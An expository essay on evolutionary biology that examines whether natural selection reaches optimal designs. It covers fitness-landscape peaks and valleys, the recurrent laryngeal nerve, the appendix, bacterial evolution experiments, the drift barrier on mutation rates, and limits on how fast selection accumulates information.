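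This argument fails if some mutations are neutral, because the lowest part of the route may be a flat stretch of several genotypes, none of which has a way up on both sides. Ivankov and Zorin (2026), in *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations*, show that such a landscape can have several peaks even if no pair of single mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis. The interaction must still exist between groups of mutations, each treated as a unit. Even between groups, it may be impossible to detect in real data, because measurement error makes small effects indistinguishable from zero.

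Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee several peaks, because a third gene may offer a way round. Kaznatcheev (2013) gives such an example in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*. In an illustration with invented fitness values, a population at abc (1.00) could move to abC (1.01), AbC (1.02) and ABC (1.04), and then lose C to reach ABc (1.05). C works like the wooden frame a mason puts under an unfinished arch, except that it spreads only because it is immediately useful. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that a landscape with very many genes could have reciprocal sign epistasis between almost every pair and still have a single peak.

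### The recurrent laryngeal nerve

The best-known anatomical candidate for a trapped design is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most muscles of the larynx (voice box). It is a branch of the vagus, a nerve that runs from the brain down the neck into the chest. The left recurrent nerve leaves the vagus in the chest, loops under the aorta (the main artery from the heart) and runs back up to the larynx. The right one loops under the artery to the right arm.

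In fish, the corresponding nerves take a short route. The vagus sends branches to the gills, and each branch passes behind the artery that supplies its gill. A fish has no neck and its heart is close to its gills, so passing in front of the artery would barely shorten the route.

Mammal embryos form a similar series of arches, each with its own artery and nerve. The rearmost arches produce much of the larynx, and the future recurrent nerve passes behind the last artery. As the neck grows, the heart and great arteries end up in the chest, and the nerve stretches because it is hooked behind the arteries.

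As the ancestors of giraffes evolved longer necks, each extra centimetre of neck added about two centimetres to the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which runs down the neck and back up. The disadvantage of the extra nerve was small compared with whatever advantage the longer neck gave. In an adult giraffe, the nerve's route from brain to larynx is now more than four metres long, many times the direct distance. The palaeontologist Mathew Wedel (2012), in *A Monument of Inefficiency*, estimated that the same detour in the longest-necked dinosaurs required nerve cells about 28 metres long.

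The detour cannot shrink gradually, because the nerve passes either behind the artery or in front of it. To pass in front, the nerve would have to take a different path in the early embryo, while the arteries are forming, and still reach the muscles of the larynx. A mutation that changed the nerve's path without guiding it to the larynx would leave the animal unable to control its airway properly.

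The nerve can also take a direct route if the artery that hooks it is missing. In somewhat under 1 percent of people, part of the usual artery to the right arm disappears in the embryo, and the right nerve runs straight to the larynx. These people can speak normally, so a direct nerve works. Another vessel supplies the arm, usually by passing behind the gullet. It is generally harmless, but in some people it presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult.

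The same change on the left would remove a vessel that the fetus needs, either part of the aorta or the channel that carries blood past its unused lungs. Surgeons have found a direct left nerve in only a handful of people, usually those whose great arteries are arranged in mirror image. The left side therefore fits the idea of a local optimum better than the right, where the benefit of a direct nerve may be too small for selection to act on.

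The detour has some known drawbacks. If the signals travel at about 50 metres per second, four extra metres delay each one by 80 milliseconds. In humans, a tumour in the chest can press on the left nerve and make the voice hoarse. Many tall horses lose the use of the muscles this nerve controls, mostly on the left, where the nerve is longer, and they breathe noisily when they gallop. The nerve's length is a plausible but unproven cause.

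The giraffe's left recurrent nerve is a strong candidate for a design flaw. Some people defend its detour because the nerve also supplies the windpipe and gullet on its way up, but the vagus passes both organs anyway and could supply them through separate branches. The nerve's path is probably also a local optimum, although proving that would require testing every single mutation that affects it.

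### Does appendicitis preserve the appendix?

The appendix is a narrow pouch, closed at one end and usually 6 to 10 centimetres long, attached to the start of the large intestine. Appendicitis, an infection of the appendix, affects 7 or 8 percent of people in rich countries at some point in their lives and can kill if untreated. If the appendix is useless, selection should favour people without one. In *Why We Get Sick* (1994), Randolph Nesse and George Williams proposed a reason why it persists.

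In appendicitis, inflammation makes the appendix swell, the swelling squeezes the artery that supplies it, and bacteria multiply in the tissue once the blood supply fails. Nesse and Williams argue that a small, thin appendix is more likely to lose its blood supply this way. People with slightly smaller appendixes would then die more often, and selection would keep the appendix large even though having none would be best.

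Appendicitis need not have been common for selection to keep the appendix from shrinking. Suppose it killed one person in 1,000 before they had children, and a mutation that shrank the appendix doubled that risk. The mutation would reduce fitness by about 0.1 percent. In an idealised population of 10,000, that is enough to make its fixation practically impossible, as it was for a harmful loss of the vitamin C gene.

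The proposal rests mainly on a plausible mechanism. It also fits the fact that infants, whose appendix is funnel-shaped with a wide opening, rarely get appendicitis. But infants differ from teenagers in many other ways, including diet and the amount of immune tissue in the appendix. Because infection makes the appendix swell, a proper test would measure it in healthy people and record who later gets appendicitis. Nesse and Williams offered no such measurements.

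About one person in 100,000 is born without an appendix and appears to be healthy. If a mutation can cause this, a population could lose the organ without passing through smaller versions. Nobody knows whether the condition is heritable, so this weakens the proposal that the appendix is stuck at a local optimum but doesn't refute it.

The other objection is that the appendix may be useful. Heather Smith and colleagues compared 533 mammal species and reported in 2017 that the appendix had evolved at least 29 times and disappeared at most 12 times. The trap could explain why mammals rarely lose an appendix, but not why so many gained one. William Parker and colleagues suggested in 2007 that it shelters helpful bacteria, which recolonise the gut after severe diarrhoea. The evidence is mixed on whether people without an appendix get more repeat gut infections, and people generally live well after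 having it removed. Any benefit is therefore probably small where water is clean and medicine is available.

Kaznatcheev mentions the appendix as a possible local optimum but notes that we do not know whether any small mutation could remove it. The appendix has evolved repeatedly, so it is more likely to provide a modest benefit than to be stuck at a local optimum. Without measurements, one could explain any apparently useless organ by assuming a hidden fitness valley.

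### Eighteen open routes out of 120

Nobody can map the fitness landscape of a whole animal, because even 300 genes with two versions each have about 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Biologists instead map small parts of microbes' genes.

In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues published a study of five mutations in a gene that lets the bacterium *Escherichia coli* break down certain antibiotics. Together, the five mutations increased resistance to one such drug about 100,000-fold. The team made all 32 combinations, from none of the mutations to all five, and measured the resistance each gave. Five mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If each mutation had increased resistance regardless of which others were present, all 120 orders would have been open to selection. Srivastava and colleagues report that resistance increased at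 every step in only 18 of them.

The other 102 orders were closed because of sign epistasis. A population that cannot benefit from one mutation yet may acquire another first, so the fact that 85 percent of orders were closed doesn't mean that 85 percent of populations would get stuck. The result shows that interactions between mutations strongly restrict the order in which selection can build even a very useful protein. The count covers only these five mutations and assumes that a population never reverses one.

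### A landscape with 514 peaks

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues mapped a much larger piece of a fitness landscape. They edited nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Each position can hold any of four letters, which gives 4^9 = 262,144 variants. They grew nearly all of them together with the drug, in six parallel cultures, and calculated each variant's fitness from how its share of the culture changed.

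Only about 7 percent of the variants made a working enzyme. The team analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants, which included nearly all the working ones, and found 514 peaks. Of these, 408 were less fit than the normal gene and only 74 had high fitness.

They then ran a million simulated populations from random starting points, using Kimura's formula for each mutation's chance of fixation. Although only 14 percent of the peaks were high, 76.5 percent of the populations reached one of them. In a second simulation, which allowed different mutants to compete within a population, 73.1 percent reached a high peak.

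High peaks were easy to reach because uphill routes led to them from so many variants. A typical high peak could be reached from 69 percent of the variants, and a typical low peak from only 28 variants. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, with its wide slopes, rather than to the Matterhorn. The genetic code partly explains this. All the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at a crucial position in the enzyme, and similar DNA codes for both, so the peaks share almost the same slopes.

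The simulated populations did well, but most did not reach the same peak. When Papkou and colleagues started 1,000 populations from the same variant, the populations ended on an average of about 30 different high peaks. From about a fifth of the starting variants, none of the 1,000 populations reached a high peak.

### How often populations get trapped

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, checked whether the result was general. They reproduced it almost exactly, at 76.4 percent, and then ran the same simulation on five other measured landscapes, including those of a yeast gene and the part of the coronavirus spike protein that attaches to human cells. In these and the full *E. coli* landscape, the chance of reaching the top 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 percent.

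The low end of that range is not impressive, since the chance was about 25 percent even in landscapes where Li and Zhang assigned every genotype a random fitness. It was that high because higher peaks tend to be accessible from more genotypes. This was true in every landscape they examined, but it did not guarantee that most populations would reach a high peak.

The number of peaks also says little about how badly populations do. Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure that takes into account how likely a population is to reach each peak and how high that peak is:

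R = 1 − Σ (chance of reaching the peak × its fitness relative to the highest peak)

Suppose a population on the landscape of ab and AB is equally likely to start at any of the four genotypes. It reaches AB about 63 percent of the time and ab about 37 percent. The fitness of ab is 95.2 percent that of AB, so R is about 0.018. More than a third of populations get trapped, but the average loss of fitness is less than 2 percent. A defender of optimality could reasonably call that a good result, though not if the population needs to reach the best genotype.

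According to their review, biologists have measured too few large landscapes to say how often natural populations get trapped. Each measured landscape is also a small piece of a larger one, where additional mutations may provide a way round a valley. However, in one set of simulations, allowing more versions of each gene made populations less likely to reach the highest peak, because it added uphill routes to other peaks as well as to the highest one.

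Sexual reproduction can help a population reach a nearby fitness peak and then help trap it there. Mating speeds up the approach by bringing together helpful mutations that arose in different individuals. But if a rare individual acquires the combination needed for a higher peak, mating with the majority tends to break that combination up. A change in the environment can free a trapped population, because it alters the fitness of genotypes and may turn the old peak into a slope.

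### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

The simulations use measured fitnesses but start from arbitrary genotypes, whereas Richard Lenski's long-term experiment follows real populations. In 1988 he founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in flasks containing a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which these bacteria normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reprints the summary of the study by Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008). No population used the citrate for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. One population had evolved the ability by generation 31,500, and its numbers grew.

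The long wait had two possible explanations. The necessary mutation might be extremely rare in any *E. coli* cell, or earlier mutations in that population might have made it more likely. Lenski's team had frozen samples of the population throughout the experiment, so Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different points in its history. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) quotes their finding of no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from samples from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. At least one preparatory mutation must therefore have arisen by generation 20,000.

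The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and switched on a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. The earlier mutations may have helped cells grow on glucose, or they may have spread along with other mutations that were helpful.

The experiment shows that a population's history can determine which improvements are within its reach. The other eleven populations may never have had the right mutations, so the experiment does not show that a fitness valley separated them from citrate use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still unclear why citrate use took so long to evolve and why it had appeared in only one population after 30 years.

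Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde doubt that the evolution of citrate use in *E. coli* depends so much on a rare history. In 2016 they and Dustin Van Hofwegen obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations, by selecting directly for citrate use. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) accept that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's flasks. The two findings are compatible because Lenski's team moves cells to fresh glucose every day, which gives a mutant that uses citrate poorly little time to benefit. Such a mutant can have a large advantage when cells spend longer on citrate alone. The difficulty of an evolutionary step therefore depends on the environment as well as the genes.

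In 2013 Lenski and his colleagues reported that their populations were also still gaining fitness on glucose after 50,000 generations, though more and more slowly. A population may fall short of a peak because it is still climbing, and in theory some climbs could last far longer than 50,000 generations.

### Climbs too long to finish

Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, distinguish two ways a process that accepts only improvements can fail. It can stop at a low peak, or take so long that it never reaches any peak, even if there is only one.

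With two versions of each of 120 genes and no sign epistasis, a population reaches the peak in at most 120 steps, because no helpful mutation becomes harmful. A climb of more than 120 steps must reverse some mutations and make them again. In the example where aB had a fitness of 1.02, a population at Ab could lose A, gain B and then regain A, improving at each step. Ribeca and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible only in landscapes with simple sign epistasis.

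With enough genes, the reversals can multiply. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes a landscape that starts with one gene and grows by four genes at a time. Each new group of four lets the population make the whole previous climb, undo its result and make it again, with nine further steps. If L is the length of the climb before the addition, the new length is 2L + 9. With n groups this comes to

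10 × 2^n − 9

steps. Five genes allow a climb of 11 steps, 41 genes one of 10,231, and 121 genes one of more than 10 billion. Shorter routes may exist in this landscape, but a process that cannot look ahead might not take them.

Artem Kaznatcheev published the best-known biological version of the argument in 2019. He constructed landscapes with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, in which a population that always takes the most beneficial mutation needs an enormous number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues quote his calculation that, with 120 genes, the climb would take longer than the age of the universe even if a new mutation spread through the whole population every second.

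His 2013 paper describes single-peaked landscapes where every genotype has an uphill route to the peak with fewer steps than there are genes. But if a population takes helpful mutations at random, the expected number of steps to the peak eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of genes as that number grows. Someone who could see the whole landscape could choose the short route, but every step on a long route is also an improvement.

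Kaznatcheev and Volgering construct a fitness landscape in which every uphill route from a particular starting genotype is exponentially long, although each gene interacts with only a few others. Even a planner who could choose which helpful mutation spreads next would not find a short route.

Some interactions between genes don't allow such long climbs. In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) consider genes that each have two versions and affect fitness individually and in pairs. If the interacting pairs form a tree, a network without loops, a climb among n genes takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps. For 120 genes the limit is 7,260 steps, which is long but finite on an evolutionary timescale. Slightly more complicated networks allow exponentially long climbs.

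Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to nature. Nobody knows whether real genomes have such landscapes, and the models leave out drift, sex and changing environments. In the *E. coli* landscape with 514 peaks, the simulated populations that reached a high peak took an average of only 5.6 steps. But that landscape covers only nine DNA letters, which leaves little room for an exponentially long climb, so the result is weak evidence about genomes with thousands of genes. The theory does establish that a population may not have reached a local optimum even in a stable environment with a single peak, so a biologist who assumes that it has needs evidence.

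## Chance and time: what selection is too weak or too slow to fix

A population can keep a worse design even when a single mutation would improve it. The benefit may be so small that genetic drift outweighs selection, or conditions may change before the mutation spreads.

### The smallest effect that selection can act on

Kimura's formula gives a new variant a chance of fixation of (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), compared with 1/(2N) for a neutral one. When s is small, 1 − e^(−2s) is almost exactly 2s, so the first chance divided by the second is

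4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Population size and selection coefficient matter only through their product. The table gives the ratio for effects of different sizes:

| Size of s | Chance if beneficial (neutral = 1) | Chance if harmful (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/N | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1/N | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1/N | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| 10/N | 40 | 0.0000000000000002 |

When a variant's effect on fitness is far below 1/N, it spreads almost equally often whether it is helpful or harmful. When the effect is far above 1/N, harmful variants practically never spread. In a real population, the N in the exponent is the effective population size. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, use 10,000 for humans and 400 million for *E. coli*. A variant that killed one human carrier in 100,000 before they had children would clearly be a flaw, but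 it would spread about 81 percent as often as a neutral one. In *E. coli*, selection would reliably remove an equally harmful variant.

### The drift barrier

Mutation rates are the best-studied example of this limit. Far more mutations are harmful than helpful, so a lower rate would seem better. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced it to zero. In his drift-barrier hypothesis, the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch proposed that selection lowers the mutation rate until the benefit of any further reduction is too small for selection to overcome drift.

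Variants that raise the mutation rate, called mutators, do harm mainly through the mutations they cause. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that in a sexual species a mutator's selective disadvantage is about equal to the loss of fitness from the extra mutations it causes in one generation. Most of these mutations are on other chromosomes, so later generations soon inherit them without the mutator.

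Suppose every child receives two new harmful mutations, each of which lowers its fitness by 0.1 percent. A mutator variant that raises the mutation rate by 1 percent adds 0.02 mutations per child and so lowers fitness by 0.002 percent. In a population of 10,000, this reduction is a fifth of 1/N, where N is the population size, and the mutator spreads about 65 percent as often as a neutral variant. In a population of a million, the reduction is 20 times 1/N, and the mutator has practically no chance of spreading.

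As the mutation rate falls, copying DNA more accurately brings less benefit, because fewer mutations remain to prevent. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes how a more accurate variant's chance of spreading declines until it equals that of a neutral variant.

Lynch's hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* reports this pattern within all major groups of organisms, with rates per DNA letter per generation that range over a thousandfold. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in 14 species for mutations that insert or delete letters (*Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*). Enzymes may have a drift barrier too. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* cites evidence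 that enzymes work slightly better in bacteria and similar cells than in organisms with more complex cells, which usually have smaller populations.

Such comparisons cannot easily separate the effect of population size from the effects of other things that vary with it. The Atlantic herring has an enormous population and a very low mutation rate, about 2 mutations per billion DNA letters per generation, but it lives in cold water, and a low body temperature might itself reduce the rate, according to *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring*.

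### Yeast that mutates more than it has to

Liu and Zhang tested the hypothesis by letting yeast evolve almost without selection. They deleted a DNA-repair gene to speed up mutation, then grew 96 lines for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each from a single cell. They then put the repair gene back and measured the mutation rate. If selection had already pushed yeast's rate down to the barrier, random mutations should nearly always have raised it. Of the 44 lines in the main comparison, 19 had a significantly higher rate than the original strain, but 13 had a significantly lower one, including ten whose rate had fallen by at least half. Deleting one gene, *PSP2*, nearly halved the rate.

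Mutation rates vary at least 540 times less among natural yeast strains than they would if selection did not act on them. Liu and Zhang conclude that selection opposes lower rates as well as higher ones. Copying DNA accurately takes time and energy, and a population with fewer mutations also has fewer helpful ones.

They then estimated the drift barrier for several species and compared it with the actual number of mutations per generation in the functional part of the genome:

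| Species | Effective population size | Estimated barrier | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 |
| House mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 |

The yeast rate is more than 3,000 times the estimated barrier, but the human rate is only about 19 times the barrier. The barrier estimates depend on several uncertain quantities, so the gap in humans is less certain than the gap in yeast.

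*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* partly defends Lynch. Bacteria that lacked one repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests they had considerable spare capacity for accuracy. This is compatible with a drift barrier, because selection acts on the total error rate, so an improvement in one system lets another deteriorate. But it doesn't explain the yeast result, because the total rate fell below normal after Liu and Zhang restored the missing gene.

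De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) find in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* that mutation rates in animals all lie between roughly one in a billion and one in 100 million per DNA letter per generation, although generation times vary a thousandfold. Effective population sizes vary much less among mammals than between mammals and microbes, so it is unclear whether drift explains the remaining differences.

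Part of the explanation may be that some mutator variants cause a certain number of mutations per year, not per generation. One of these would cause 40 times as many extra mutations in a human generation of 30 years as in a mouse generation of nine months. Long-lived species usually have smaller populations and so more drift, but selection against these mutators is also stronger in them. Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, looked for this effect in eight mammal species. After puberty, the cells that produce eggs and sperm accumulated fewer mutations per year in species with longer generations. The mouse rate was nearly five times the human rate. Eight species is a small sample, and the aye-aye, a lemur, was an outlier.

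There is also direct evidence of selection against mutators. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* notes that the number of new mutations a person passes on is partly heritable, so humans must carry mutators. De Manuel and colleagues report that the few mutators geneticists have located in mammals are very rare, as expected if selection removes them.

Another approach explains mutation rates without using population size. According to *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, temperature, body mass, generation time and genome size may together explain more than 90 percent of the variation in mutation rates per generation. Drift could still play a part, because large, long-lived animals tend to have small populations. The drift barrier remains a good explanation of why vertebrates mutate more per generation than microbes, but the yeast experiment is strong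 evidence that selection does not always lower the rate to that barrier.

### How drift helps a population cross a valley

Drift can also help a population find a better design. In the landscape of ab and AB, one route to the higher peak led through Ab, which was 2 percent less fit than ab. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation with a 2 percent cost has a chance of fixation of about one in 10^349. In a population of 50 the chance is

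u = (1 − e^(0.04)) / (1 − e^(4)) ≈ 0.00076

or roughly 1 in 1,300. The population could then climb to AB by ordinary selection.

Even so, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, a particular mutation would arise about once in a million generations in a single population of 50 animals, and would become fixed only about once in 1.3 billion generations. Across a thousand separate populations of that size, it would become fixed in one of them about every 1.3 million generations.

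Very large populations can also cross without Ab ever becoming common, because mutation B may arise in one of the few carriers of A before selection eliminates them. If the two letters are so close together that mating hardly ever separates them, this would happen about once in a million generations in a population of a billion animals, but only once in 100 billion generations in a population of 10,000. In this example the medium-sized population is the least likely to cross.

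In his shifting-balance theory, Sewall Wright imagined a species divided into many small local groups that exchange few migrants. Drift carries one group across a fitness valley, and selection takes it up the higher peak. The group then grows and sends out migrants that spread the new combination of genes to the others.

Ronald Fisher doubted that populations were often small enough, or that a landscape with many genes would have many true peaks. In 1997 Jerry Coyne, Nick Barton and Michael Turelli attacked the last stage of Wright's theory. Migration has to be rare enough for the groups to drift apart but common enough to spread the new combination, and mating with residents tends to break that combination up. They also found few adaptations that Wright's theory explained better than ordinary selection did. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended Wright with experiments in which selection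 among groups of flour beetles had large effects. The experiments show that the last stage can work when an experimenter chooses the groups, but not how often it happens in nature.

Drift can move a small population toward a higher fitness peak, but it also does the population serious damage by fixing harmful mutations that don't lead to one. Those mutations are probably far more common than the ones that do.

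### Lactase persistence and the lag behind a changing environment

Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Many people of European descent keep making it as adults because of a one-letter DNA change near the lactase gene. The variant is dominant, so one copy is enough. Milk fat in pottery shows that people in Anatolia were using milk about 9,000 years ago, when this variant was absent or very rare.

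How fast such a variant spreads depends on how many copies an animal needs. The formula 2 ln(N)/s assumes that every copy adds the same advantage, so it is unsuitable for lactase. The following times are for a variant whose full effect is a 5 percent advantage:

| Type of variant | Generations from 1% to 50% of copies | Generations from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant (one copy gives 5%) | 115 | 2,150 |
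| Additive (one copy gives 2.5%, two give 5%) | 187 | 190 |
| Recessive (only two copies give 5%) | 2,060 | 114 |

A beneficial dominant variant becomes common quickly but takes a long time to replace the last copies of the old variant, because most of those are in people who also carry the new one and are no worse off. A beneficial recessive variant spreads slowly at first because its first carriers have only one copy and gain nothing from it.

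If a generation lasts 28 years, a dominant variant with a 5 percent advantage takes about 3,200 years to go from 1 percent to half of all copies. Starting from a single copy in a population of 10,000, it takes up to another 3,000 years to reach 1 percent. A useful mutation that appeared when people began to drink milk would therefore need several thousand years to become common, and about nine in ten such mutations would disappear by chance before then.

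The history in Europe roughly fits. Richard Evershed and colleagues reported in 2022 that the variant first appears in ancient DNA from about 4700 BC and was not common until around 1000 BC. But they found that the amount of milk people used in a region did not predict how fast the variant spread there. Most adults without it can drink some milk with little harm, and yoghurt and cheese contain less lactose. Evershed's team suggested that the variant mattered most during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea could kill. Part of the delay may therefore reflect weak selection for much of the period.

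If conditions change often, a population may never catch up. In a thousand years, a dominant variant with a 5 percent advantage would rise only from 1 percent to about 5 percent of the gene's copies. If the advantage then disappeared, nearly everyone would still have the old version.

### Haldane's cost of selection

Lag limits how fast one variant can spread. In 1957, J. B. S. Haldane asked how many variants could spread at once. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) works through his argument, starting with organisms that have one copy of each gene.

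Suppose a new variant has share p, the old one has share q = 1 − p, and carriers of the old one have a disadvantage of s. In each generation, selection eliminates a fraction sq of the population, while p rises by about spq. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/p, and adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives a total cost of

C = ln(1/p₀)

The selection coefficient cancels out, so the total number of deaths is the same whether a variant spreads fast or slowly. For a variant that starts as one copy in 1,000, the total is 6.9 times the population size. It is twice as high for an additive variant in a diploid population, and far higher for a recessive one. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical figure for mammals. If selection can eliminate 10 percent of a population per generation, one replacement takes the equivalent of 300 generations.

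Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If selection replaces one gene variant with another every 300 generations, the two lines together could have accumulated about 3,300 adaptive differences, but their genomes differ at some 30 million letters. Kimura concluded that most such changes must be neutral, and biologists now widely accept that most DNA changes spread by drift.

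Whether 3,300 is the maximum number of adaptive changes depends on whether each change requires separate deaths. Nelson defends the limit with an example from the biologist George Williams. In it, 10,000 beneficial variants are spreading, each with a 1 percent effect on fitness, and an average animal has the worse genotype at 1,000 of those genes. An animal with the best genotype at every gene would leave over 23,000 offspring, which is impossible for a mammal.

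But no such animal would exist. If the genes vary independently, the number of worse genotypes has a standard deviation of only about 30. An animal two standard deviations better than average has 940 of them and is about 1.8 times as fit. Selection can favour such animals without any of them having thousands of young, and each death of an animal with many worse genotypes contributes to many replacements at once. The number of deaths required is therefore a serious limit when variants spread one after another, but thousands of variants can spread together without each requiring a fixed number of additional deaths.

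### A speed limit in bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura used Haldane's cost to calculate a rate of information gain. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

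In 1995 Robert Worden derived an upper limit on the information expressed in an organism's body and behaviour. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it: if each pair has N offspring, a species can gain at most about

log₂(N/2)

bits per generation in the long run. Four offspring per pair allow one bit and 16 allow three. For example, a species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half brown gains one bit when all have blue. Worden argued that the limit also holds for sexual species, though he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

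The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. In his model, a genome has G letters, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 letters set at random, average fitness is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. Every pair has four young and the better half survive, so the survivors average about 40 more good letters than their whole generation. Mating then reshuffles the letters and restores much of the variation, so the next round of selection gains nearly as much. The gain per generation is proportional to the square root of G. Without recombination, MacKay found a gain of only about one bit.

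Part of the disagreement is about whether to count good letters or bits of information. The first generation of selection raises the share of genomes with the good letter at each position from 50 to 50.4 percent. That adds an average of 40 good letters per genome, but only about half a bit of information. The two measures get closer as selection continues. When three quarters of the letters are good, a generation adds about 27 good letters and 43 bits. A large population would have nearly all the good letters after about 250 generations, an average of 40 bits per generation, compared with the one bit that Worden's formula allows.

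Worden replies that additive fitness is absurdly unrealistic. A protein's folding is not a sum of independent contributions from its letters, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so Worden argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum. The point about folding is good, but using a product instead of a sum changes little by itself. If each good letter multiplied fitness by the same amount, the animals with the most good letters would still be the fittest, and MacKay's selection would keep the same half. MacKay's result is in doubt only where a variant's benefit depends strongly on which other variants are present.

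Worden also doubts that sex could make a complex trait spread faster. In his example, a trait worth 40 bits evolves in ten successive steps, each with a 2 percent advantage, and gains about 0.03 bits per generation. Sex does little to speed up any one step. MacKay's population evolves quickly because thousands of variants spread at the same time. A more serious problem for MacKay is that the good variants in his model are already common at the start, whereas a real population often has to wait for a useful mutation.

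Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. The older limits were roughly C, so the new limit can be N times higher. Very strong selection gains only about one bit per unit of C, because much of that selection just makes a variant spread faster than necessary. Weak selection is far more efficient because it mainly changes which variant eventually takes over the population.

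In one of their simulations, 40 individuals carried 1,000 genes, each with a selection coefficient of 0.01. That is 0.4/N, so selection was too weak to control any one gene reliably. Yet the population maintained 88 bits of information in a trait that all the genes influenced. The limit of about 1/N therefore applies to each variant separately, and selection can still shape a trait if thousands of weak variants contribute to it.

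With an effective population of 10,000, the new limit would allow humans to acquire 600 million bits in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely, since some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction would have undone earlier gains. But Worden can no longer rely on a proven limit of a few bits per generation to infer that human brains contain very little new design. The inference may still be correct, but supporting it would require evidence from brains and genomes.

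### A failed bound on the human genome

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can maintain against new mutations. He assumed that in each generation mammals undergo about one bit of selection and one DNA letter in 100 million mutates, and that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. Selection could then protect about 100 million letters, so at two bits per letter, the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

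Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and its output did not match. In an addendum, he reports that the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation and advised readers not to cite it.

The mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. If animals carry n harmful mutations on average, the number varies between animals by about √n, so removing the half with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly √n. In an idealised population with one genome copy per individual, a genome of three billion letters would acquire 30 mutations per generation. If selection perfectly picked out the half with the fewest harmful mutations, it could offset the new ones while each genome carried only about 2,300. Real selection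 is much less precise, but the example shows that 25 megabytes is not a general maximum.

Sex is essential to this result. Hledík and colleagues cite a proof by Chris Watkins that populations without recombination cannot maintain more than roughly ln(N)/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate per letter, however strong selection is. The older limits are thus still relevant to asexual organisms.

Much of the human genome may still have no function. Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection at less than 15 percent, based on DNA evidence that is independent of Yudkowsky's calculation. They add that the rest could still contain considerable information, spread over many letters whose individual effects are too weak to detect.

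## Evolved systems that come close to physical limits

Drift, fitness valleys and slow change keep organisms from reaching the best design, but a few evolved parts work almost as well as the laws of physics allow. How strongly these parts support the claim that selection optimises depends on where each physical limit comes from and how far the part falls short of it.

### Seeing a single photon

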